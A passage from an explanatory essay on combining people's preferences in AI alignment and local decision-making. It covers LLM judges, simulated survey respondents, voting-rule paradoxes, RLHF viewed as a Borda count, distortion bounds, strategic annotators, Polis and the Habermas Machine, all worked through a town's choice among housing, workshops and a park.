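Human ratings are slow and expensive, so both benchmarks also use language models as judges. In CommunityBench's writing task, GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash voted on which model's reply best suited the community. GPT-4o was also one of the models being judged, as was Grok-4, which is closely related to Grok-4-Fast. If the judges favour a style they share with a model being judged, that model will rank higher whether or not the community likes the style.

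Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how well their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict people's ratings. They gave it a participant's opinion and some of their other ratings, and had it predict how that participant would rate a new answer. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking, where 1 means identical rankings. But each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven. Ranking all eight by the judge's scores gives a correlation of about 0.26. The judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but people put it seventh. These scores cover only 15 political questions and the models scored close together, so small errors could easily reorder them. Even so, a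 developer who relied on this judge would probably have picked the wrong model.

### How many people is a simulated respondent worth?

Some researchers go further and have language models answer surveys in people's place, a practice called silicon sampling. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure the results in a unit that a council can use. A model is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a survey of r random people:

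r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error. V is the average squared error from treating one random person's answer as the whole result. For a single question, V is Σ θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true share for each option. For the town's 45/35/20 split, V is 0.635. The model that predicted 80/15/5 has a squared error of 0.35² + 0.20² + 0.15², or 0.185. A model with this average squared error would be worth between three and four residents.

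Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, they were worth 7 to 49. The newer polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

Adding more models hardly helped. All 16 together were as useful as 25 respondents, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

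Giving the model real answers helped much more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself and about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half of the other questions. The gain was larger for subgroups. The model was worth 27 members of a subgroup without real answers and 163 with the real overall result for the question.

Much of that improvement comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of all residents and 75% of renters support a plan, but a survey finds that only 45% of residents do. The model was 15 points too high overall and probably too high for renters too, so the council can keep the predicted 15-point gap between renters and all residents and estimate renters' support at 60%. This correction alone raised the model's worth from 27 to 116.

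These figures cover one question at a time. A simulation could match the community on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real residents don't. If half a town wants new housing and half wants lower taxes, for example, these might be the same people or two opposing camps. A council would need to know which before offering a compromise.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested how well simulated people represent real people. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space, measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person, and divided this by the distance between real people and their nearest real neighbour. They used the distance that 95% of people fall within, to focus on the people a simulation serves worst. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another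 human sample would.

| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey, US | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real results | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The two simpler methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. The six language models were also small or ran with little or no reasoning. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap, but no setting beat the statistical model that linked pairs of questions.

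### Who the simulations get wrong

Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins, simulations of particular people, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to the companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These two errors can reinforce each other. If every simulated renter wants new housing and every simulated owner opposes it, the town looks more divided than it is, and the simulation omits the owners who would welcome new flats.

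*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found that ordinary statistical models trained on real respondents to a Taiwanese election survey lose variation, as language models do. The language models predicted people's answers to unseen questions correctly 52% of the time, within six points of the best statistical model. Accuracy ranged from 67% on party attitudes to 23% on sovereignty, so a good average can hide failure on a contentious subject.

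Simulations are less accurate for populations with little presence online. In Bang and colleagues' tests, even the best model provided only as much information as 13 to 17 respondents on survey programmes such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. In Singapore, earlier research described in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35–44.

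Models probably have similar trouble with languages that have little text online, since there is less to learn from. Their values can also shift with the language of the prompt, as they did in Hindi. But these results compare populations rather than languages, so they can't show how much of the error comes from language. OvertonBench wouldn't detect the problem because all its participants were English-speaking Americans.

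### A first draft, not a substitute

Cost is the main argument for simulation. Tewari reports in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. A simulation costs far less and can run overnight. A council could use one to test a questionnaire, look for likely objections to a plan, or decide which groups to interview first. If the simulation is wrong at this stage, the council can still correct it using the real survey.

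Simulation can also make a small survey more accurate. Bang and colleagues combine real responses with a model's prediction, which they count as a certain number of extra respondents. Suppose 30 interviews in a city put support for a plan at 50%, and a model that counts as 20 respondents predicts 60%. The combined estimate is (30 × 50 + 20 × 60) / 50, or 54%, and on average such estimates are as accurate as 50 interviews. On surveys the researchers hadn't used to set the weights, combining 20 real respondents with the models was as accurate as surveying 43 people.

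The method works best when the council spreads its interviews across all the questions. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding Claude Fable 5.2's simulated answers was as informative as 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was as informative as 72. A council should look for an old survey before it pays for a simulation, because the survey may be even more informative. When the weekly poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as informative as 286 respondents.

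These averages are a poor guide to how accurate a model will be on a single important decision. Half of the best model's squared error came from the worst-predicted tenth of questions, and nobody can be sure in advance which those will be. A dispute over one local site could easily be among them, since few people outside the town have written about it. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for such decisions. In a town of 100 residents, a model would save little anyway, because the council can ask everyone.

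Better models will weaken the objection that simulating residents is inaccurate, but the objection in principle will remain. The Pew Research Center says the point of polling is to ask real people. A resident who answers a survey can reject its options, write in an answer of her own, such as "library", or change her mind after talking to a neighbour. If the council simulates her answers instead, she can do none of these things and may never learn that it counted an opinion as hers.

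## Combining conflicting aspirations with voting rules

Suppose the council has asked all 100 residents to rank the three plans for the empty site. Group A's 45 members rank them housing, workshops, park; Group B's 35 rank them park, workshops, housing; and Group C's 20 rank them workshops, park, housing. The council has to choose a voting rule to combine these rankings.

### Three winners from one set of ballots

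Plurality voting counts only first choices, so housing wins with 45 votes. If the council adds a runoff between the two leading plans, Group C's votes go to the park, which beats housing 55–45. Borda count gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, so workshops win:

- Workshops: 45 × 1 + 35 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120
- Housing: 45 × 2 = 90
- Park: 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 90

Workshops would also win a head-to-head vote against either alternative, 55–45 over housing and 65–35 over the park. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner.

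If the council has only the rankings, the strongest case is for workshops. Housing is the last choice of 55 residents, and the runoff eliminates workshops before anyone can compare them with the park. But only 20 residents want workshops most, and the rankings don't show whether the other 80 would be nearly as happy with workshops as with their first choice or almost as unhappy as with their last.

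Now suppose the council also knew how much each resident would benefit from each plan, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Residents | Housing | Workshops | Park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total benefit | 100 | 45 | 36 | 41 |

A council that wanted the highest total would choose housing, although it gives 55 residents nothing. One that wanted to protect whoever does worst would choose workshops, the only plan that gives everyone something. Choosing between these two principles is a moral decision that better data wouldn't settle.

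Nobody can calculate the totals from the ballots either. If Groups A and B valued workshops at 0.32 instead of 0.2, workshops would have the highest total, at 45.6, but every resident's ranking would stay the same.

### When majorities go in circles

Suppose Group B moves housing up to second place, above workshops. Housing now beats workshops 80–20, workshops beat the park 65–35, and the park beats housing 55–45. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

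If the council holds two votes in a row, whoever sets the order can choose the winner, because the plan held back for the second vote will win. If workshops face the park first, workshops win and then lose to housing. If the first vote is instead between housing and workshops, housing wins and then loses to the park.

Borda count avoids the circle and picks housing, with 125 points against 90 for the park and 85 for workshops. But removing the last-place plan can change the winner. If the workshops' developer withdraws, the park beats housing 55–45.

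The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these troubles are not peculiar to any one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he set for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
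- **Independence.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a commentary on Arrow's paper of the same name, describes his proof as a proof by contradiction that starts from two people and three options. A common modern proof shows that the first four conditions together make one person a dictator, and the town's circular rankings are enough to show how.

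A group is decisive if the collective ranking must follow its members whenever they all agree. The whole town is decisive, by unanimity. Suppose that Groups A and B together are also decisive. Both prefer housing to workshops, so the town must rank housing above workshops. If the town also ranks the park above workshops, Group B has prevailed against everyone else, because only Group B prefers the park to workshops. If it doesn't, workshops are at least level with the park, so housing must rank above the park, which only Group A wants. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed alone on one pair of options, and by independence it always will on that pair.

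Its power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Group A can put housing above the park against everyone else's wishes. If it ranks housing first, the park second and workshops third, while all other residents put the park first, then everyone prefers the park to workshops. The town must therefore rank housing above the park and the park above workshops, and so housing above workshops. This holds however the other residents rank housing against workshops, so Group A controls that pair too. Repeating the argument makes Group A decisive on every pair. Group A can then be split as in the first step, and so on until one resident decides for the town.

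Each solution gives up one of the conditions. Borda count gives up independence, while another solution relies on people's rankings having some structure. The town's original ballots fit on a line from housing through workshops to the park because nobody ranks workshops, the middle plan, last. When everyone's rankings fit a line like this, majority preferences can't go in a circle, and the middle person's favourite, here workshops, wins. Once Group B moves housing up, each plan is some group's last choice, so no such line exists. A council can check whether ballots have this structure but can't assume they will.

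A council can also stop requiring a full ranking and choose by lot when majority preferences form a cycle, or it can ask people for more information than rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen drew the more useful lesson that rankings carry too little information for a good collective choice.

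### Why voters may not tell the truth

Under plurality voting, housing wins if everyone votes honestly. Group C likes housing least, so its 20 members would do better to vote for the park, their second choice, which would then win 55–45. Voters can also manipulate a runoff. If 13 members of Group A pretend to want workshops most, the first round gives the park 35 votes, workshops 33 and housing 32. Housing is eliminated, and workshops then beat the park, which is Group A's last choice.

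The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that changing the voting rule won't fully prevent strategic misreporting. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship. The usual proof builds on Arrow's theorem. It compares two options by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and checking which one wins. If misreporting never helps, this comparison respects unanimity and depends only on how voters rank those two options, because otherwise somebody could gain by changing the rest of their ballot. Together, the comparisons form a ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so the ranking must have a dictator, who also determines the winner under the original rule.

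The theorem shows only that some voter could gain by lying in some situation. Lying can easily backfire when voters don't know how others will vote. Under Borda count, for example, Group B might try to defeat workshops by falsely ranking housing second. Housing, Group B's true last choice, would then win with 125 points. A council could also restrict itself to plans that fall along a line and choose the middle resident's favourite, or draw one ballot at random and follow it. With a random ballot nobody has a reason to lie, but the town would have a 20% chance of getting a plan that only 20 residents put first.

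### RLHF as a Borda count

A developer who pools annotators' comparisons to train a reward model is also running an election, one that ranks answers by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and P(y over z) the chance, under the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator picks y over z. The best fit is where a small change to any score would no longer improve it. At that point, for every answer y,

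average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of the share of annotators who prefer y to z

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, which increases with r(y). So the answer with the highest Borda score also has the highest r.

In the town's original ballots, the average win rates are 60% for workshops and 45% each for housing and the park. If the council trained a reward model on these comparisons, workshops would score about 0.41 and the others 0. The model would reproduce the average win rates but predict the wrong margin in every individual contest. It would predict that workshops beat each rival 60–40, when the true results are 55–45 and 65–35, and that housing and the park tie, when the park wins by ten votes.

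The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. Developers who keep only the majority's verdict on each pair get a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Workshops then get two wins, the park gets one, and housing gets none. With the circular ballots, all three options tie with one win each.

A Borda score averages an option's win rates against its rivals, so it also depends on which rivals are on the list. This matters because language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Housing wins with the circular ballots described earlier, but if the council's model drafts four nearly identical park plans instead of one, workshops win, even though 80 of the 100 residents prefer housing to workshops. Workshops beat all four park plans, which raises their average win rate to 56%, while housing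 loses to all four and drops to 52%.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight in training the more close neighbours it has. Someone still has to decide what counts as close. Two park plans that a language model classes as similar might be very different for a resident who uses a wheelchair.

### Can training break a unanimous vote?

Under a true Borda count, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred one scores higher. Real reward models lack this guarantee because they calculate scores from answers' features instead of setting each score separately, so adjusting a model to fit one comparison better can worsen its fit to another. Earlier work had found that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under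 Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether more flexible models would solve the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a reward model can still rank two answers against the voters' unanimous preference, even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. In their construction, two answers lie very close together and all voters agree on which is better, but many answers around them divide the voters. The disputed comparisons affect the total error far more, so training uses the model's limited flexibility to fit them and gets the unanimous comparison backwards.

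They treat written principles as the voters, which makes unanimity a realistic concern. Thousands of annotators will rarely all prefer the same answer, but one answer will often be better by all of three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The failure would be to give that answer a lower reward.

A weighted-feature model is guaranteed to respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are the same size. If the sizes vary, covering the directions evenly does not guarantee this. No real dataset is this regular, but developers can at least rescale the differences and check which kinds of comparison are missing.

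Majority consistency fails even with the ideal data. It requires the reward model to agree with the majority on every pair whenever the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable here, since the model would switch completely from one group's values to another's when support for the second group's values rose from 49% to 51%.

These theorems show that failures exist but don't establish how often they occur. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

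### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A reward model has to put answers in a single order, which misrepresents people whose majority preferences go in a circle. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by working directly with the head-to-head results. Define the margin

M(y, z) = share who prefer y to z − share who prefer z to y

and imagine two players who each choose an answer, or a set of probabilities for choosing among answers. The first player's payoff is the margin between their two choices. Nash learning trains the model towards the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent. In voting theory, that strategy is a *maximal lottery*. Over the whole population, no other answer or mixture of answers beats it on average.

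With the town's original ballots, the lottery gives workshops a probability of 100% because they beat every other plan. With the circular ballots, the margins are 0.6 for housing over workshops, 0.3 for workshops over the park and 0.1 for the park over housing. The lottery then gives each plan a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which comes to 60% for the park, 30% for housing and 10% for workshops. Against housing, for instance, the lottery gains 0.6 × 0.1 when it draws the park and loses 0.1 × 0.6 when it draws workshops, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against the other two plans.

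The park does well because workshops, the only option that beats it, lose so heavily to housing. Residents may find that hard to accept as a reason for building a park, and a lottery is a strange way to choose what to build on a site that the town can build on only once. A lottery suits a chatbot better, since a chatbot answers similar questions thousands of times.

Maximal lotteries have an advantage over Borda count because exact copies of an answer don't affect them, though near-copies can. They are also less pluralistic than they sound. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that when a majority prefers one answer, Nash learning tends to give that answer almost every time. It guarantees that people will prefer its answer to any rival's at least half the time, but asking it for more answers may only repeat the same one.

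One proposal is to train a model to be sampled k times, with the user picking the best answer. The training game has k + 1 players, and each is rewarded when its answer beats all the others' at once, which encourages players to serve people whom the others neglect. In at least k/(k + 1) of cases, or 75% for three answers, the resulting model offers at least one answer that the user likes as much as a rival model's single answer. No method can guarantee more in general. The approach requires that each user can choose for herself, so a town with only one site can't use it, but a group that adopts several statements can aim for a slate that represents its members in proportion.

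### Distortion: how much benefit comparisons can lose

Plurality, Borda and Nash learning all work from rankings or comparisons, so all of them can miss the option that would benefit people most. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. Let AvgUtil be the average benefit across a population, with each person's benefit between 0 and 1. The distortion of a method f is

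dist(f) = worst case, over all populations, of [best achievable AvgUtil / AvgUtil of what f chooses]

In the town, the average benefit is 0.45 for housing and 0.36 for workshops, so a rule that picks workshops has a ratio of 0.45/0.36 = 1.25. A rule's distortion is its largest ratio across all possible populations.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). Here u is the person's benefit and β measures how reliably they choose the option that benefits them more. They show that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

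D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people.

For example, suppose the council has spare money, and nine residents in wheelchairs would gain 1 from a ramp and nothing from anything else. The other 91 residents would gain nothing from the ramp, but 0.04 from a flower bed, a bench or any of a long list of other small improvements. At β = 5, the nine choose the ramp over the flower bed 99% of the time, while the 91, who barely care, choose the flower bed only 55% of the time. Overall, this comparison is a 50–50 tie, as is every other comparison on the list. The ramp would produce about two and a half times as much total benefit as any other option, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. The loss occurs because a person who cares 25 times as much can't choose the ramp 25 times as often.

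The table gives the bounds as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Developers usually keep the new model close to the original during training, so the last column better reflects practice.

| Method | Free to give any answer | Has to stay close to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |
| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
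| RLHF | At most D(β)²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

At β = 5, D(β) is about 2.5, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average. The upper bound for RLHF is about 6.4, which guarantees only 16%. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the trained model can give. In the proof, nearly all the comparisons involve one answer, c, that the original model almost never gives. The trained model has to stay close to the original, so it can only choose between two other answers, a and b. A tiny minority loves b, and most people get a little from a. Because the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c, b can score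 higher even though a benefits people far more.

In the 2026 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, found that the mismatch entirely explains the exponential growth. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is the largest log ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparison data and how often the original model gives it. When the two frequencies match, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best any method can do, so they call it a "decent utilitarian aligner".

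On the main worry, the reply seems right that disagreement alone doesn't make RLHF collapse. Developers can keep B small by drawing most candidate answers from the model they are about to train, but this is in tension with the advice to show annotators more varied answers, which the model rarely gives. The defence is also narrower than the title suggests, because the unavoidable loss still grows with β and a method can do well on average while failing the people with wheelchairs every time.

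Asking each person for slightly more information would help with the unavoidable part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a group whose members are all indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can, under fairly mild assumptions, and so can asking people to pick the best of three. The time someone takes to choose also indicates something about how strongly they feel.

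Another approach is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning so that the D(β) guarantee holds for every group on a list at the same time. The main difficulty is that groups can overlap. For example, a tenant over 65 belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Their method keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group, combines the sets for the groups a person belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

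In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy test, though, and the method requires the system to know which groups its users belong to. It also can't help with a shared decision, since the town can't build housing for Group A and a park for Group B on the same plot.

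### Annotators with an agenda

Annotators who care what a model will do have the same reason to misreport as Group C. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can ruin the result for everyone. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees with all the others reports a strong preference for a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, which gives her great influence over the trained model.

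Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, which is 1% for 100 annotators. Such a method must either obey one annotator, even if all the others disagree, or always choose between the same two options, even if both are nearly worthless.

They propose settling for a method that leaves annotators little to gain by lying. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five annotators' weights on formality are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the last annotator exaggerates and reports 40, the average rises from 2.4 to 9.6, but the median stays at 2. The method also uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. It approaches the best achievable result as the numbers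 of annotators and comparisons increase, provided that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. That is a strong assumption, since more formal answers are often longer too.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reached a more reassuring result about pooled RLHF. They assume that people's benefits are weighted sums of known features, that annotators make no mistakes, and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. If every annotator also has the same chance of labelling any question, the trained model affects people as if it had picked an annotator at random each time and followed that person's choice, a procedure in which nobody can gain by lying.

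The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, an 80–20 split among annotators tends to produce an 80–20 split in answers, so exaggeration achieves nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that search for the highest total reward, where a small change in the total can switch the answer completely. Developers who optimize heavily for reward are closer to the second case, so they shouldn't assume their annotators have no reason to lie.

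Following a random person can also reduce the total benefit. In the town, the expected total would be 41.8, compared with 45 for housing. The loss has no upper limit when a few people care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the loss in those sets was limited.

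The chatbot data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. Some of them would have been worse off than with answers chosen by coin toss, whether the model followed random annotators, used ordinary RLHF or maximised total benefit. The researchers then set a floor on each person's benefit. Maximising the total with this floor in place is the same as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor lowered the average benefit, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people with unusual preferences. A council would face the same question about Group B's most isolated resident, and it could use the calculation only to find out how much benefit the others would lose if she were protected.

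### What no rule supplies

A proof by the economist John Harsanyi supports using weighted totals. He showed that if a society's preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' benefits. But the proof doesn't provide the weights or a way to compare one person's benefit with another's.

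In the town's table, everyone's best plan is worth 1 and everyone's worst is worth 0. This assumes that a family about to lose its home has no more at stake than a neighbour who would like a nicer view. If Group C's members stand to gain twice as much as the table shows, the totals become 45 for housing, 47 for the park and 56 for workshops. The council can't learn this from their choices among the three plans, because someone whose numbers all doubled would still make the same choices. If she chooses more consistently, she may only be paying closer attention. Asking what people would pay favours those with money, and giving everyone the same number of points to spread across the plans again assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The council has to make some judgement about need, and it can draw on facts from outside the vote, such as who is homeless.

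It also has to decide whether to count people or groups. If the three groups have equal weight, workshops win with 1.4, against 1.3 for the park and 1 for housing. If the council then splits Group A into tenants and owners with the same preferences and counts them as two groups, housing wins with 2, against 1.6 for workshops and 1.3 for the park. Whoever draws up the list of groups can therefore decide the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors concentrates power in whoever does it. They add that in ordinary RLHF, the choice of annotators already sets weights without discussion.

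Some values may have no common scale. *The Specification Trap* objects that RLHF has to turn annotators' incompatible values into a single reward signal, and the same difficulty can arise within one person. Suppose builders find old graves on the site, and a resident can't say whether leaving them undisturbed matters more or less than 40 new homes. If she thought the two mattered equally, a forty-first home would make her favor building. If it doesn't, she neither ranks one above the other nor considers them equal, so no pair of numbers can represent her view. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its defenders conclude that the values can't be ranked, while critics reply that she may be unsure of a ranking that exists.

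A reward model can't record either possibility. If the resident has to choose between the graves and the homes, she will pick one, perhaps a different one each time, and training will give the two similar scores, as if she were nearly indifferent. A form that let her answer "I can't compare these" would at least show the council the difficulty. The council could then treat the graves as a limit on what it may build, like a right that no vote may override, or it could decide between the two and give its reasons.

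## Writing statements that a divided group can endorse

A voting rule can only choose among the plans on the ballot. If most residents could live with a row of flats along the road and a small park behind it, the council won't learn that from rankings of housing, workshops and a park. Somebody has to write the compromise down first. Residents can write it themselves, or a language model can draft a group statement, which is a text meant to express what a group, or a stated part of it, would endorse.

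### Polis

Polis is open-source software that lets people propose statements and vote on them. It dates from 2012 and became famous through vTaiwan, a public consultation process that used it to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. An organiser starts a conversation with some short statements on a topic. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to each other, but they can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

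The software then groups people who vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a point in space, finds the few directions in which people differ most, and sorts people whose points are close together into clusters. Its report lists the statements that divide the clusters and those that all the clusters approve.

Polis ranks statements by their approval across clusters, which it calculates by multiplying the clusters' rates of agreement. Suppose its clusters in the town match Groups A, B and C. If 80% of A, 80% of B and 70% of C agree with "Keep the old trees", it scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45. If everyone in A and B agrees with "No deliveries before nine", but only 10% of C does because its members want the workshops, it scores 0.10. The delivery statement has more supporters, 82 compared with 78, but ranks far below the one about trees. Some social feeds use a similar idea, called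 bridging-based ranking.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations with nearly 6.9 million votes and found that the clusters depend partly on the software's design. Polis can report only two to five clusters. It found five among the 104 people who voted online in a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation (*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, 2025), so software without that limit might have found more. Polis also starts each update of the clusters from the previous version, so nobody can reproduce the published clusters from the votes alone.

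Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements in their conversations, so a good compromise added on the last day will probably collect few votes. Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the complete votes after a conversation closes. This seems wise, because press reports and research papers often present the number of clusters as a finding about the public. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary made with a social choice method than by Polis's own summary.

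Even with better analysis, Polis would still depend on a participant to think of each compromise and fit it into 140 characters.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that writes the compromise for the group. Their Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who talks to each person privately and then proposes a text. One question takes about 15 minutes:

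1. **Opinions.** Each member of a group of about five has five minutes to write what she thinks about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most people also give their reasons.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what she wrote.
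4. **Simulated election.** A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. **Real election.** The members rank those four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. **Critiques.** Each member privately writes what she would change about the winning statement.
7. **Revision.** The system goes through steps 2 to 5 again, this time using the critiques as well. The members then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

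The Schulze method picks the option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. When majorities go in a circle, it compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as the weakest victory in it. In the town's circular ballots, housing beats workshops with 80 votes and workshops beat the park with 65, so the chain from housing to the park has a strength of 65. The park's direct win over housing has a strength of 55, so housing finishes first. As with maximal lotteries, adding exact copies of a statement doesn't affect the result.

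The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, but its fairness depends on how accurate the reward model's predictions are. If the model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in a second language, their simulated votes in step 4 will be wrong, and the statements they wanted may never reach the real election.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled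 for length.

That is a modest margin over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's greater advantage is probably speed, since it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes. The comparison also left out the critiques, which improved the statements. Members of three other sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. People might like a text more after working on it, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank new statements, some of which didn't incorporate the critiques. The groups gave higher ranks to the statements that did.

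The process also left groups less divided. The researchers scored each group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scored 60 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Scores didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. However, groups seem to have converged by a similar amount when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than AI mediation in particular.

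In a final test, 200 people who matched the British population met in groups for three weekly online sessions. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit didn't move.

Such shifts could come from good arguments or from a slant in the machine's wording. The researchers found no link between how often the statements favoured one side and how many people moved to that side. This suggests that slanted positions didn't cause the shifts, but the check would miss a statement that took a balanced position and left out one side's best argument. The sessions also had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief could end up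 agreeing on it.

### Does the minority survive?

To measure the influence of dissenters, Tessler and colleagues used an encoder to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight w that best fits

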